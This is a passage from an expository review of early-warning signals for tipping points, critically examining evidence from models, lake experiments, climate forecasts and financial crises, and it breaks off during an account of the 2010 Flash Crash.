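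If the last term is +u³ instead, the bifurcation is subcritical. The usual indicators change in the same way as the system approaches it, because they depend on recovery from small displacements, where the u³ term hardly matters. But there is an unstable equilibrium on either side of the resting state, at a distance of √(−μ), and both move closer as μ rises. When the system crosses one of them, it moves far from the resting state.

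Sanders and colleagues tried to tell smooth transitions from abrupt ones before they happened. Their method estimates how fast u is changing at each moment and fits that speed with a multiple of u plus a multiple of u³. A negative coefficient on u³ suggests a smooth change, and a positive one suggests an abrupt change. They tested the method on 100 simulated records of each kind at many distances from the bifurcation, with lengths from 1 to 5,000 units of time.

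With the longest records, the method separated the two kinds almost perfectly at a recovery rate of about 10, well before the rate fell to roughly 3.5, where random shocks would probably have tipped the subcritical system already. At a recovery rate of 10, a typical recovery takes a tenth of a unit, so these records covered some 50,000 recovery times. For a lake that recovers in a week, that is more than 900 years of data. Records of 100 to 500 units approached perfect separation only close to the point where accidental tipping became frequent. Records shorter than 10 units mostly scored an AUC below 0.7, and the shortest did slightly worse than chance near the bifurcation.

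Stronger noise helps the method, because larger fluctuations reveal more of the u³ term, but it also makes early tipping more likely. In Sanders and colleagues' second model, observing a whole spatial field instead of a single number shortened the record needed. Accidental tipping also seemed more likely in the spatial system, perhaps because a large fluctuation at any one place can start the transition. All the tests used simulated data from equations whose form the researchers already knew. An analyst with a real record would have to work out the form too.

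### Noise that imitates slowing down

Signals can also rise when the recovery rate hasn't changed. Checking that autocorrelation and variance both rise guards against mistaking stronger shocks for slower recovery, but only if each shock is independent of the last. Shocks from real weather often aren't independent, since wet years tend to follow wet years.

Suppose a system keeps 0.37 of any displacement from one measurement to the next, as in the stable case computed earlier, and let φ be the correlation between one shock and the next. The lag-1 autocorrelation of the system is then

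(0.37 + φ) / (1 + 0.37φ)

With independent shocks, the autocorrelation is 0.37. If φ rises to 0.4, the autocorrelation rises to 0.67 and the variance increases by about 35%, even if the individual shocks are no larger and the system recovers as fast as before. If the weather gradually becomes more persistent over a century, an analyst will find a steady upward trend in both indicators. Comparing the record with surrogate data that have constant properties won't show that the trend is misleading, because the weather really has changed.

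Dakos et al. and Global Tipping Points both recommend computing the same indicators for the driver. If the autocorrelation of rainfall has risen along with the forest's, the rainfall may explain the forest's trend. The check works only when the driver is independent of the system, and in the Amazon it isn't, because the forest recycles moisture into rain. A trend in Amazon rainfall could therefore be a symptom of a weakening forest.

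Changes in instruments can also cause trends. Satellite records often join data from several sensors, and newer sensors usually have less measurement error. Because that error is random from one reading to the next, reducing it raises the autocorrelation and lowers the variance. Global Tipping Points suggests checking whether the two move in opposite directions, since a real loss of stability should raise both. Analysts can also use data from a single sensor, but this shortens the record.

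### The prosecutor's fallacy

Much of the evidence that the signals work comes from old records. Researchers choose a system that changed suddenly and check whether the indicators were rising before the change. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that this procedure can make the signals seem to work even when there was nothing to detect.

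They took the name from a criminal case, *People v. Collins*. An expert witness testified that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched. The Supreme Court of California reversed the decision in 1968. The chance that an innocent person matches the evidence differs from the chance that a person who matches is innocent. In a large population, the first can be tiny even when the second is not.

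Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that settles at a healthy size but dies out if it falls below a threshold. They held every condition constant, so no tipping point was approaching. Over 50,000 units of time, 266 of the populations still collapsed by chance. For each collapse, they took the record from shortly beforehand, calculated the variance and autocorrelation in a sliding window half the record's length, and measured the trend in each with Kendall's tau. The tau values leaned clearly towards positive trends compared with those from a random sample of runs. A second model showed a similar bias.

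This happens because a population that is pulled back towards its healthy size can escape only through a rapid run of bad luck. Several steps in the same direction look like high autocorrelation, and a long excursion adds variance, so both indicators rise if the excursion fills enough of the last windows.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that the alarm was wrong even though these populations did collapse. When it was raised, the populations were still likely to recover, because the pull back to the healthy state was as strong as ever. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), their follow-up, found rising variance in large chance excursions whether or not they ended in a transition. Cutting the record off before the final excursion would remove the bias, but in real data nobody knows exactly where that excursion begins. In a system that really is approaching a fold, the resting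 state also moves, so an early cut would discard some of the true signal.

Boettiger and Hastings did better with a stricter method. They fitted an explicit model of a system approaching a fold and found no false positives in the 266 records, but they warn against concluding that such methods are immune to them. Even data that match a method's assumptions can be too sparse. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) shows this by plotting how many transitions an indicator misses against how many false alarms it raises. Replication is the more reliable remedy, because an experimenter who runs many copies of a system and keeps all the results, including those from copies that never collapse, has not selected the evidence.

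In their 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues found that 67.8% of 229 studies of real data reported a positive result and only 3.4% a negative one, with the rest mixed or inconclusive. They call the result impressive but advise caution, because most of the studies looked back at already known transitions, many used simple or laboratory systems, and journals prefer positive findings. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* raises the same concern about studies that focus on systems known to have shifted.

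At best, the 67.8% gives some indication of how often a signal precedes a known transition. People who must act on a signal need to know how likely a transition is once the signal appears, which also depends on how common transitions are. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) explains this difference for honey bees, and judges a signal by whether it distinguishes colonies that later collapse from those that survive.

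### Predicted dates and the Atlantic circulation

In 2023, Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen published *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. According to Ashwin and colleagues, the paper estimates a range of tipping times using the extrapolation worked through earlier, which draws a straight line through the square of the recovery rate and extends it to zero. The theory supports this method if the circulation is approaching a fold and its driver changes steadily.

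Small errors in the autocorrelation can change the predicted date by decades. In the earlier example, the autocorrelation rose from 0.37 to 0.61 over 75 years of half-yearly measurements, and the line reached zero in about year 100. With a window of 100 measurements, the standard error of the later value is about 0.08. If everything else is known perfectly, an estimate two standard errors too high, at 0.77, gives a predicted date of about year 80, which is 5 years after the measurements end. An estimate two standard errors too low, at 0.45, gives year 207, which is 132 years after they end.

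Ashwin and colleagues describe a debate over how much early-warning signals can predict. They cite Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, and Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*. Ashwin and colleagues' own objection is that, even with perfect estimates, a trend that fits the past very well over a long period may not continue to the tipping point.

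One test of extrapolating the recovery rate used a model that meets the method's assumptions almost ideally, with one fold, weak noise and a driver that rises smoothly. The driver levelled off at half its critical value in about half the runs and at 1.5 times its critical value in the others. The method distinguished the two groups well shortly before the crossing and over short horizons, but its skill dropped quickly for earlier predictions or longer horizons.

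They then let the driver rise and fall back, peaking at either 75% or 125% of the critical value. The forecasts had substantially less skill, and far from the threshold they could have none. In the runs with the lower peak, the system had been losing stability, so the indicators were correct even though the forecast was wrong. Climate drivers reverse over some timescales, and people may reverse them on purpose. A system may also tip in stages. The Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica, for example, may have three tipping points. In that case, the trend before one stage doesn't help predict when the next will happen.

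Defenders of the signals reply that they can be useful without predicting when a system will tip. Dakos and colleagues consider comparing similar ecosystems one of the most useful applications. "Resilience maps" rank places by how well they recover now, without estimating how close any of them is to a threshold, and managers can use the ranking to set priorities. If the indicators are read as measures of recovery, they aren't wrong when recovery slows and a smooth change follows, and they needn't be wrong when a driver reverses and the system doesn't tip. Global Tipping Points interprets the indicators similarly, and adds that reading them as warnings of a tipping point first requires independent evidence that the system can tip.

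This answers the objections about dates and smooth changes fairly well. It doesn't help with persistent weather or a badly chosen variable, because the indicator then mismeasures recovery. Ashwin and colleagues also object that abandoning prediction "somewhat defeats the utility" of an early warning. A water authority could use a ranking to decide which of forty lakes to treat first, but it wouldn't know whether the worst had two years left or fifty.

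## The record in ecology

Ecologists have tested the signals on laboratory cultures, whole lakes and decades of monitoring records. The signals generally did worse when the investigators had less control. In the laboratory, investigators can choose what drives the change, run many cultures and leave some undisturbed for comparison. With a monitoring record, they have only one history and must work out afterwards what drove it.

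### Laboratory populations

Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, gradually cut the food of some replicate populations of water fleas and fed the others steadily. Signs of slowing down distinguished the two groups as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before food became too scarce for a population to sustain itself. The steadily fed populations matter because they show how the indicators behave when no threshold is approaching.

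This extinction was a transcritical bifurcation rather than a fold, because the sustainable population shrinks smoothly to zero as food runs short, with no sudden jump. The experiment confirms that populations recover more slowly from disturbances as they near a threshold, but only for this more gradual kind.

A fold requires a population that does better when crowded. Dai and colleagues (2012), in *Generic indicators for loss of resilience before a tipping point leading to population collapse*, used budding yeast, which breaks down sucrose outside the cell, so neighbours share the sugar and a sparse culture can starve where a dense one thrives. Every day they moved part of each culture into fresh medium, and the driver was how heavily they diluted it. They ran replicate cultures at different dilutions to map the stable density (the valley floor in the earlier picture) and the density below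 which a culture died out (the ridge). As these two densities came closer together, fluctuations in density grew larger and lasted longer.

In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart and colleagues (2012) measured recovery directly in cyanobacteria, the photosynthesising bacteria that form scums on lakes. Strong light harms these bacteria, but a dense culture can survive it, up to a point, by shading itself. They disturbed a culture slightly and timed its recovery. As the tipping point came nearer, recovery slowed over a wide range of conditions and autocorrelation rose. They concluded that random disturbances make it impossible to predict when a collapse will come, but that the indicators might be used to rank systems by resilience.

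Neither of these two experiments gives a lead time that would apply to a lake. They show the signal appearing before the driver reaches the threshold, and how many days of warning that gives depends on how fast the driver changes. In their 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues describe both experiments as mostly demonstrations of principle, which seems fair for one species in a vessel with one known driver.

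### Whole lakes

Carpenter and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, ran a similar experiment on an entire lake. They added largemouth bass over three years and left a neighbouring lake alone as a reference. Bass eat the small fish that eat zooplankton, so adding them changes how heavily zooplankton graze the algae, and in time the food web reorganised around the new predators. Variance and autocorrelation rose during this change, and the warnings were visible more than a year before the transition was complete.

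The signals appeared while the food web was already reorganising, and nobody knows when it became too late to prevent the shift by removing the bass. A manager watching the lake might have had anywhere from no time to a year to act.

The reference lake guards against one of the false alarms described in the last section. Persistent weather would have raised autocorrelation in both lakes, so a rise in only one points to the fish as the cause. But the experiment had only one manipulated lake, so the comparison can't rule out other causes peculiar to that lake.

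### Stopping the nutrients when the alarm sounded

*Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings* (Pace et al., 2017) describes the clearest test of acting on a warning. The researchers gradually added nitrogen and phosphorus to a small lake in Michigan to trigger a bloom of cyanobacteria, having decided in advance which readings would make them stop. They compared it with a lake that received no added nutrients, which showed how the indicators behave in an ordinary summer, and with a lake that received nutrients throughout regardless of its indicators, which showed what happens if nobody reacts.

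The alarm used each day's measurements to update the variance and autocorrelation in a rolling window. A statistical method called quickest detection then compared these indicators with those from the unenriched lake and accumulated evidence that the two lakes had diverged. When the evidence crossed the preset boundary, the additions stopped.

A standard form of quickest detection keeps a running score R:

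R today = (1 + R yesterday) × L

L is the probability of today's reading if the lake has departed from its reference, divided by the probability of the same reading if it hasn't. In an invented example, L is 0.5 on ordinary days and the score settles at 1. A single strange day with L at 10 raises the score to 20, but it falls to 10.5 the next day and keeps falling. If L instead stays at 2, which is only mild evidence on any one day, the score rises from 1 to 4, 10, 22, 46, 94 and 190, crossing a boundary of 100 on the sixth day. The method can therefore detect a modest, lasting change without raising an alarm at every isolated odd reading. A higher boundary reduces false alarms but delays true ones.

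After the additions stopped, algal pigments fell quickly, and the lake came to resemble the unenriched one. The lake that kept receiving nutrients had a large bloom. In a statement from the University of Virginia (2017), Pace said the first warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom. Stephen Carpenter, a co-author, gave a range of two to about six weeks in PBS Wisconsin's *Study shows possible way to head off algal blooms*. Earlier forecasts had given only a few days' notice. Carpenter also said they had prevented the bloom. The paper's title calls it a reversal, which is probably more accurate because the algae were already multiplying when the nutrients stopped.

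The experiment shows that a rule fixed beforehand and applied to live data can give a warning early enough for a remedy to work. The investigators had no comparison lake where they stopped adding nutrients later, so the experiment doesn't show that a delay would have made the remedy fail. The quick recovery also suggests that the lake hadn't crossed a tipping point with much hysteresis, or that it had no such tipping point.

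The remedy was also about as fast as possible, because the people watching the indicators were adding the nutrients themselves and could stop. Most lakes get their nutrients from farms, sewers and their own sediment, which no one can shut off quickly, and modelling suggests that warnings can come too late for slow remedies. Pace said the approach depends on being able to cut nutrients rapidly or treat the algae, and that it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start.

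### More blooms, and one lake that didn't bloom

A later paper, *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments*, reports that blooms followed five of six nutrient additions to whole lakes. Each time, at least one indicator signaled the peak in chlorophyll between 1 and 57 days before the bloom. Many short-term measures would be possible within 57 days, but hardly any within one.

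"At least one indicator" is a generous standard, because the investigators tracked standard deviation and autocorrelation in both algal pigments and dissolved oxygen, which gave them at least four chances to be right. If four independent indicators each had a 20% chance of a false alarm, at least one would give a false alarm 59% of the time. Only one of the six cases had no bloom, so the experiments also provide little evidence about the false alarm rate.

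Another enrichment experiment, though it covered only two lakes, supports the usual advice to read the indicators together. One lake had clear water and the other was stained brown. The clear lake had a bloom of cyanobacteria, which the indicators forecast. The stained lake had no bloom, but its autocorrelation rose significantly about 14 days after enrichment began. Its standard deviation did not rise until day 80, along with a modest increase in chlorophyll. Relying on autocorrelation alone would have led to a false alarm in the second week, but waiting for both indicators to rise would have led to the right call in both lakes.

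Buelo, Pace and Carpenter, with others, studied false alarms by pooling experiments with and without added nutrients. Signals measured over time appeared more often when a bloom was coming than when none was. Signals measured across the lake's surface on single dates varied greatly from one date to the next and overlapped heavily between the enriched lake and its reference. In contrast, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, had found that variance and correlation across the lake's surface changed before an induced bloom, with no discernible change in the reference lake. Spatial signals are hard to study in lakes because wind and currents mix the water, and two conflicting experiments don't settle whether the signals are reliable there.

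Sampling frequency is a further complication. *Time scale of resilience loss* (2019) analyses an experiment in which investigators also stopped fertilisation when they detected a warning, in this case rising autocorrelation in frequent readings of chlorophyll fluorescence. An instrument in the water can take such readings every few minutes, but at most of the world's monitored lakes, a person collects samples by boat only once or twice a month.

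### Lakes that nobody manipulated

Lake sediments preserve evidence from before monitoring began. In *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition to a eutrophic lake state*, Wang and colleagues (2012) studied sediments from Lake Erhai in south-western China, which changed from clear to turbid and nutrient-rich. They found that variance began to rise 10 to 30 years before the shift while autocorrelation fell, although slowing down should raise both. They interpreted this combination as flickering, and a mathematical model of the lake showed the same pattern.

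This early warning is less robust than Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes claim. An analyst in 1990 who followed the standard rule of waiting for both indicators to rise would have dismissed it. Sediment layers may also cover different numbers of years, and layers that average over more years vary less, so a change in how fast mud settles can produce a trend in variance by itself. And Erhai is a single lake, chosen because it was known to have shifted.

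Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues, in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (2016), tested the signals about as fairly as monitoring data allow. They chose five lakes with well-documented shifts: Müggelsee in Germany, Veluwemeer and Zwemlust in the Netherlands, Lake Washington in the United States and Võrtsjärv in Estonia. Across these lakes they picked 14 variables that ecologists already had reason to think were involved in the shifts, and they cut each record off where the variable jumped. Two variables jumped twice, which made 16 series. They computed autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness and the density ratio, which compares slow fluctuations with fast ones, for each series.

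In 14 of the 16 series, at least one indicator moved as theory predicts, which is about the number expected by chance. A trend goes either up or down, so an uninformative indicator would still move in the predicted direction about half the time. The density ratio rose in exactly the same ten series as autocorrelation, so the four indicators provide only three separate tests. If three uninformative indicators moved independently, at least one would do so in the predicted direction in seven-eighths of the series, or 14 of 16 on average.

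The other counts are little better. Out of 64 trends, 36 went the expected way, where coin tosses would give about 32. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in 5 of the 16 series, where coin tosses would give about 4. Against surrogate data, only 3 of the 64 trends were significant for more than half of the window lengths tried, and 32 were never significant. The coin-toss comparison is rough, because trends in real data aren't coin tosses, but by that comparison the indicators did little better than chance.

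Gsell and colleagues also tested how early the signals would have been visible by cutting off the last year of each record, then the last two, and so on. Some indicators still showed the expected trend more than ten years before the shift. In 17 cases the trend kept the expected sign however much they removed, down to the minimum record of three years. They suggest that these lakes may have been unstable for a long time, or that the records were too short to tell. Either way, a warning trend that is present throughout the record is little help in deciding when to act.

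Infrequent sampling may help explain the poor results. Algae reproduce within days, so samples taken every two weeks or every month miss much of their recovery, and autocorrelation was low throughout and sometimes negative. But the indicators did no better in series sampled every two weeks than in those sampled monthly. Neither the length of the record nor the size of the shift made a detectable difference. Gsell and colleagues couldn't check for false alarms because they had no comparable lakes that hadn't shifted.

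### Nine lakes, with the stable series left in

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) made that missing comparison in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. They first tried to establish which shifts in plankton records from nine lakes were critical transitions, their term for abrupt shifts through a fold. They treated each lake's phytoplankton (algae and cyanobacteria) and zooplankton separately. To qualify, a group's values had to jump both over time and when plotted against environmental conditions, a combined measure of temperature, nitrate and phosphorus. The values also had to cluster around two levels, and both states had to occur under some of the same conditions, as hysteresis implies.

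Four of the 18 groups passed: the zooplankton of Lake Kasumigaura in Japan and Lake Monona in Wisconsin, and the phytoplankton of Lake Kinneret in Israel and Lake Washington. The two groups did not both pass in any lake. By these criteria, several shifts that earlier studies had accepted as regime shifts were abrupt changes of some other kind.

They then split the records into 44 series from groups heading for a critical transition and 242 from groups that weren't, and measured how often each method classified a series correctly. Besides the usual sliding (or rolling) window, they tried an expanding one, which starts small and grows with each new measurement. This method gives a warning when the indicator passes a threshold. They also tried EWSNet, a neural-network classifier of the kind described earlier. The table gives the probability of a correct classification, with 95% credible intervals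 where O'Brien and colleagues report them in the text of their paper.

| Method | Monthly data | Yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Several series combined, expanding window | 0.59 (0.38–0.77) | 0.71 (0.47–0.87) |
| Single series, expanding window | 0.57 (0.37–0.75) | 0.67 (0.45–0.84) |
| Several series combined, rolling window | not clearly different from 0.5 | not clearly different from 0.5 |
| Single series, rolling window | not clearly different from 0.5 | 0.29 (0.14–0.51) |
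| EWSNet | about 0.41 | about 0.41 |

Every interval in the table includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Analysing a single time series in a rolling window, the method used in most of the literature, performed worst on yearly data.

EWSNet's average hides the fact that its two versions failed in opposite ways. One correctly identified 92% of the monthly series that transitioned but only 20% of those that did not. The other, trained on rescaled data, identified 12% and 77% respectively. Applied to 44 transitioning and 242 other series, the first version would raise about 40 true alarms and 194 false ones, so 17% of its alarms would be right. If every series were flagged, 15% of the alarms would be right. O'Brien and colleagues still see a use for EWSNet where missing a transition does much more harm than intervening needlessly, but anyone willing to accept that many false alarms could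 flag every series without running the network.

In one respect, the test made the signals look more reliable than they would be in practice. O'Brien and colleagues tried several ways of removing trends and seasonal cycles, and kept whichever gave the best results on the transitioning series. Someone monitoring a lake in real time couldn't do that, and the choice raised the probability of a correct answer by as much as 0.24.

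In other respects the test was harsh. Many of the series followed a single genus of plankton, and a genus may not slow down when its lake does, as the silent collapses in the last section showed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and regard their test as one of naive use. An alarm before an abrupt shift also counted as a mistake if the shift wasn't a critical transition, though a lake manager wouldn't mind being warned of such a shift. The classification is a best guess, since hysteresis shows up only if conditions have at least partly reversed, so some of the 242 series may have been misclassified.

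So the results are good evidence that the standard indicators won't do much better than chance on an ordinary monitoring record when the analyst doesn't know which species to watch or what is driving the lake, but they give little reason to doubt that slowing down occurs in lakes. O'Brien and colleagues would rather ecologists measured stability directly, whether or not a tipping point is near. Defenders of the signals had already fallen back on a similar position.

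### Why the reviews look better

In the 2024 review by Dakos and colleagues, by contrast, 67.8% of studies were positive, 24.7% mixed, 4.8% inconclusive and 3.4% negative (the published shares add up to slightly more than 100%). They searched for papers on tipping points and warnings from 2004 onwards, found 887 and kept the 229 that had computed an indicator on real data. Of these, 43.6% were in ecology, 22.6% in health, 14.6% in climate, 12% in the social sciences and 7.6% in the physical sciences.

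Laboratory data made up 20.7% of the sources and field experiments 7%, so easy conditions explain only part of the difference. Most of it probably comes from which cases people study and what they count as a success.

Studies of known transitions can't produce a false alarm. An indicator that always signals a transition would be positive in every such study, but on the 286 series that O'Brien and colleagues used, it would be right 44 times, or 15% of the time. The review counts a study as positive if it identified a warning, while O'Brien and colleagues also required no warning where no transition followed. A method can therefore do well by the review's standard and badly by theirs, even if neither assessment contains a mistake.

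The unit of counting also differs. Dakos and colleagues write that the signals detected a tipping point almost 70% of the times they were used, but the figure is a share of studies, and a study counts once whether it tests one series or sixteen. A study's success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. In the data of Gsell and colleagues, it is 88% if one indicator per series is enough, 56% if every trend counts separately, 31% if autocorrelation and standard deviation must rise together, and 5% if a trend must be significant for most window lengths. Dakos and colleagues acknowledge that the studies they reviewed used different tests and significance levels, and they don't know how much this encouraged researchers to search for a positive result.

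Their breakdown contains a hint that it did. Variance and autocorrelation, which many people have tried on many systems, gave every kind of result. Indicators designed for one particular system always gave positive results. Dakos and colleagues suggest that tailored indicators may suit their systems better, which is plausible. But the same pattern would appear if people published each new indicator with the case in which it worked, and nobody tried it again.

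Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes reviewed the ecological evidence in 2026. They think analysts should read the indicators as probabilities that resilience is changing, and don't think the indicators can predict an imminent collapse. They also want analysts to ask how a system is likely to tip before computing anything. The theory should work best in shallow lakes, which have a slow driver and a fold bifurcation. Coral reefs mostly succumb to heatwaves, storms and disease, so weak signals are unsurprising there. In fisheries, managers most need to judge fishing itself, but fishing makes a stock more variable whether or not the stock is near collapse, and so distorts the indicator they would use.

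They consider the most serious gap, in every type of ecosystem they cover, to be the lack of a forward test under working conditions, with thresholds set beforehand, decisions based on them and the outcome checked. The Michigan experiment did all three, but its investigators controlled the nutrient supply. Nobody seems to have repeated it on a lake where other people control that supply.

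## The record in finance

Early-warning signals should be easier to test in finance than in ecology, where data are usually scarce. Stock markets have recorded prices every trading day for more than a century, and some exchanges now publish them every minute. But the people and programs that make up a market also watch it for patterns they can profit from, which makes testing more difficult.

### Prices before a crash

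In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* (2016), Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues studied the daily closing values of three American share indices (the Dow Jones, the S&P 500 and the NASDAQ), one German and one British. For each crash, they took the 1,000 trading days up to the index's peak. In the Dow, this peak came at least a month before the crash. They removed the trend, computed the indicators in a sliding window of 500 days, and measured how the indicators changed over the last 250 days.

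The Dow's variance rose strongly before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, while its autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none. The pattern was similar in the other indices, with weaker statistical support in the S&P 500 and the NASDAQ.

They then searched 115 years of the Dow for every episode in which variability had risen almost without interruption (a Kendall's tau above 0.9). They found 16 and matched nine of them to economic crises, which covered every crisis on their list. They counted the other seven as false alarms.

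The signals were matched to crises loosely, though. One signal counted as a warning of the 1929 crash had ended by May 1927. Another was matched to a 1983 crisis in Israel, which is an odd event to pair with a signal in the Dow. The signal before the dot-com crash began in December 1995, so anyone who sold on it would have waited more than four years for the crash.

Guttal and colleagues conclude that the crashes were not tipping points of the usual kind. They found that variance rose but autocorrelation did not, which is what stronger shocks produce in the formulas given earlier. They reproduced this pattern in a simple model with two valleys by gradually strengthening the shocks, without changing the landscape, until one pushed the system into the other valley. Their analysis can't show whether the growing shocks in real markets came from outside or from the traders themselves.

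Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, ran a similar test on four crises, with shorter windows. They used six daily series: share indices and, for 2008, also the TED spread (the gap between the interest rate banks charge each other and the rate on US Treasury bills) and the VIX (a measure of the volatility options traders expect). They tested the last 200 trading days with a window of 100, and the last 500 with a window of 250. The table gives the trend in autocorrelation (τ) and, in brackets, the probability of a trend at least that large arising by chance.

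| Series and crisis | Last 200 days | Last 500 days |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, Black Monday 1987 | 0.78 (0.045) | −0.57 (0.84) |
| Hang Seng, Asian crisis 1997 | −0.29 (0.67) | 0.39 (0.25) |
| NASDAQ, dot-com crash 2000 | −0.67 (0.90) | −0.56 (0.83) |
| S&P 500, 2008 crisis | −0.64 (0.87) | −0.56 (0.83) |
| TED spread, 2008 crisis | 0.49 (0.19) | −0.38 (0.70) |
| VIX, 2008 crisis | −0.60 (0.87) | −0.51 (0.83) |

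Only Black Monday passes the usual 5% significance threshold, and only in the shorter record. In three of the six series, the sign of the trend depends on the length of the record.

Diks and colleagues also tested the standard deviation and mutual information, a measure of dependence that can pick up nonlinear links. That makes 36 tests in all, of which about two should pass at the 5% level by chance, and two did. The second, in the TED spread, disappeared when the researchers corrected for a few turbulent weeks that had distorted the estimate. They describe the evidence as mixed, but with only one pass left in 36 tests, it seems to me closer to no evidence.

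They did not confirm the rise in variability either, though they note that their windows, crises and significance tests differed from those of Guttal and colleagues. Gatfaoui, Nagot and De Peretti (2016), in *Are critical slowing down indicators useful to detect financial crises?*, also got mixed results for the 2008 crisis. Their results varied from series to series across ten European exchanges and the United States.

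Researchers disagree about how variability changes before a crash. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 had recognisable precursors, among them accelerating growth and volatility that was "often decreasing or stable". Guttal and colleagues found rising variance before the same four crashes. Part of the conflict may come from definitions, because variance around a price trend differs from the volatility of daily returns. Guttal and colleagues computed both, and volatility did not rise consistently before the 2000 crash in the Dow or the S&P 500. But a supervisor who had to choose one measure in advance would get different warnings depending on the choice.

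### Why prices hide the slowing down

If a rise in a share's price today made another rise likely tomorrow, traders who noticed would buy today and push the price up until little of tomorrow's gain was left. This competition keeps the autocorrelation of daily returns close to zero.

A price is the running total of its returns. If the returns are unpredictable, their autocorrelation is near 0, and the price has no resting level to go back to. The correlation between one day's price and the next then stays close to 1 both in calm times and before a crash. Neither measure is therefore much use for judging stability.

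Analysts therefore subtract a smooth trend from the price and study the deviations. But this can produce a recovery rate that the market doesn't have. Take a running average A that moves a fraction w of the way towards each new price p:

A today = A yesterday + w × (p today − A yesterday)

The deviation d = p − A then follows

d today = (1 − w) × (d yesterday + today's change in price)

If the price changes are unpredictable, the lag-1 autocorrelation of d is exactly 1 − w, so it depends only on the analyst's choice of w. It is 0.9 when w is 0.1 and 0.8 when w is 0.2. The smoothers in the studies above have no such simple formula, but they too produce autocorrelation that depends on the analyst's settings when prices are close to a random walk. This is one reason Diks and colleagues built their comparison series by drawing real daily returns at random and adding them up again. Series made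 this way contain whatever the smoothing creates by itself.

Traders can remove a pattern only where they can trade on it quickly and cheaply. Diks and colleagues cite a study by Tan and Cheong that found critical slowing down in the US housing market before the subprime crisis. That would fit, since people can't buy and resell houses quickly. Guttal and colleagues doubt whether the housing result would hold if the analysis used different settings.

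### Signals in who depends on whom

The stability of a financial system also depends on things that prices may not reveal, such as which banks have lent to which. In *Early-warning signals of topological collapse in interbank networks*, Squartini, van Lelyveld and Garlaschelli (2013) mapped the Dutch interbank network for each of the 44 quarters from 1998 to 2008, using reports that banks filed with their supervisor. Each map included between 91 and 102 banks, with a link wherever one bank's exposure to another exceeded €1.5 million.

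The number of banks and the number of links hardly changed in 2008. What changed was the pattern, and in particular how often two banks had exposures to each other in both directions. To judge whether a count was unusual, Squartini and colleagues compared it with random networks that shared some features of the real one:

z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the count

The result depended on which random networks the real one was compared with. Against random networks that matched only its size and number of links, the number of two-way pairs dropped abruptly in 2008 with no build-up. The second comparison used random networks that also gave each bank its actual number of lenders and borrowers. In this comparison, the counts stayed close to those expected until the end of 2004. The difference changed sign in the first quarter of 2005 and then grew steadily until 2008.

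For more than four years from 2000, there were also unusually many one-way loops, in which bank A owes B, B owes C and C owes A. Because these contracts are private, the banks may not know that their risk comes back to them, and they may all charge too little for it.

Supervisors who know only each bank's totals often fill in the network by assuming the most likely pattern. Squartini and colleagues show that this method would have hidden the warning completely. The filled-in network is essentially the same as their second comparison, so it shows no deviation from that comparison in any quarter.

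They found this in hindsight, using data from one country that end with the crisis. They also note that the crisis began in August 2007, so the last two quarters of their "pre-crisis" phase overlap with it. A supervisor in 2005 would have seen a statistic change sign but would have had no earlier crisis to help interpret it.

Quax, Kandhai and Sloot (2013) looked for dependence between banks in the prices of interest-rate swaps, contracts that exchange a fixed interest rate for a variable one over a set number of years. They reasoned that if banks depend more on each other, prices for different contract lengths will share more information. They computed the mutual information between the one-year swap and each longer one from the latest 300 daily returns, fitted a curve to its decline across contract lengths, and took the distance over which it halved, which they called the information dissipation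 length. They counted it as a warning when this length rose more than two standard deviations above its average over the previous 750 trading days.

The first clear warning appeared in the dollar market 118 trading days before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, and in the euro market 67 trading days before. In the same data, autocorrelation gave a sustained warning only for one-year euro swaps, with a window of about 1,000 days, and the warning disappeared when the window exceeded 1,250 days.

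UvA Computational Science, in announcing the work, claims that the indicator could have given an automatic warning three to six months before the bankruptcy. The calculations support this, but Quax and colleagues already knew the date of the bankruptcy when they chose the indicator and its threshold. Their threshold also produced clusters of warnings about once every three years, so anyone relying on it would have had to decide which cluster to act on.

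Later work has the same weakness. *Identifying early-warning signals of critical transitions with strong noise* applied a different method to the same Lehman swap prices and also found a warning, but a second success on one bankruptcy adds little evidence. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* also used past data. It tracked how strongly European stock markets clustered together and reported that they switched rapidly between clustered and unclustered phases before they tipped.

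### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% in minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. The securities regulator (SEC) and the futures regulator (CFTC) wrote the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

A fund manager had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are S&P 500 futures, worth about $4 billion in total. According to the official account quoted in Drum (2010), the program was to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

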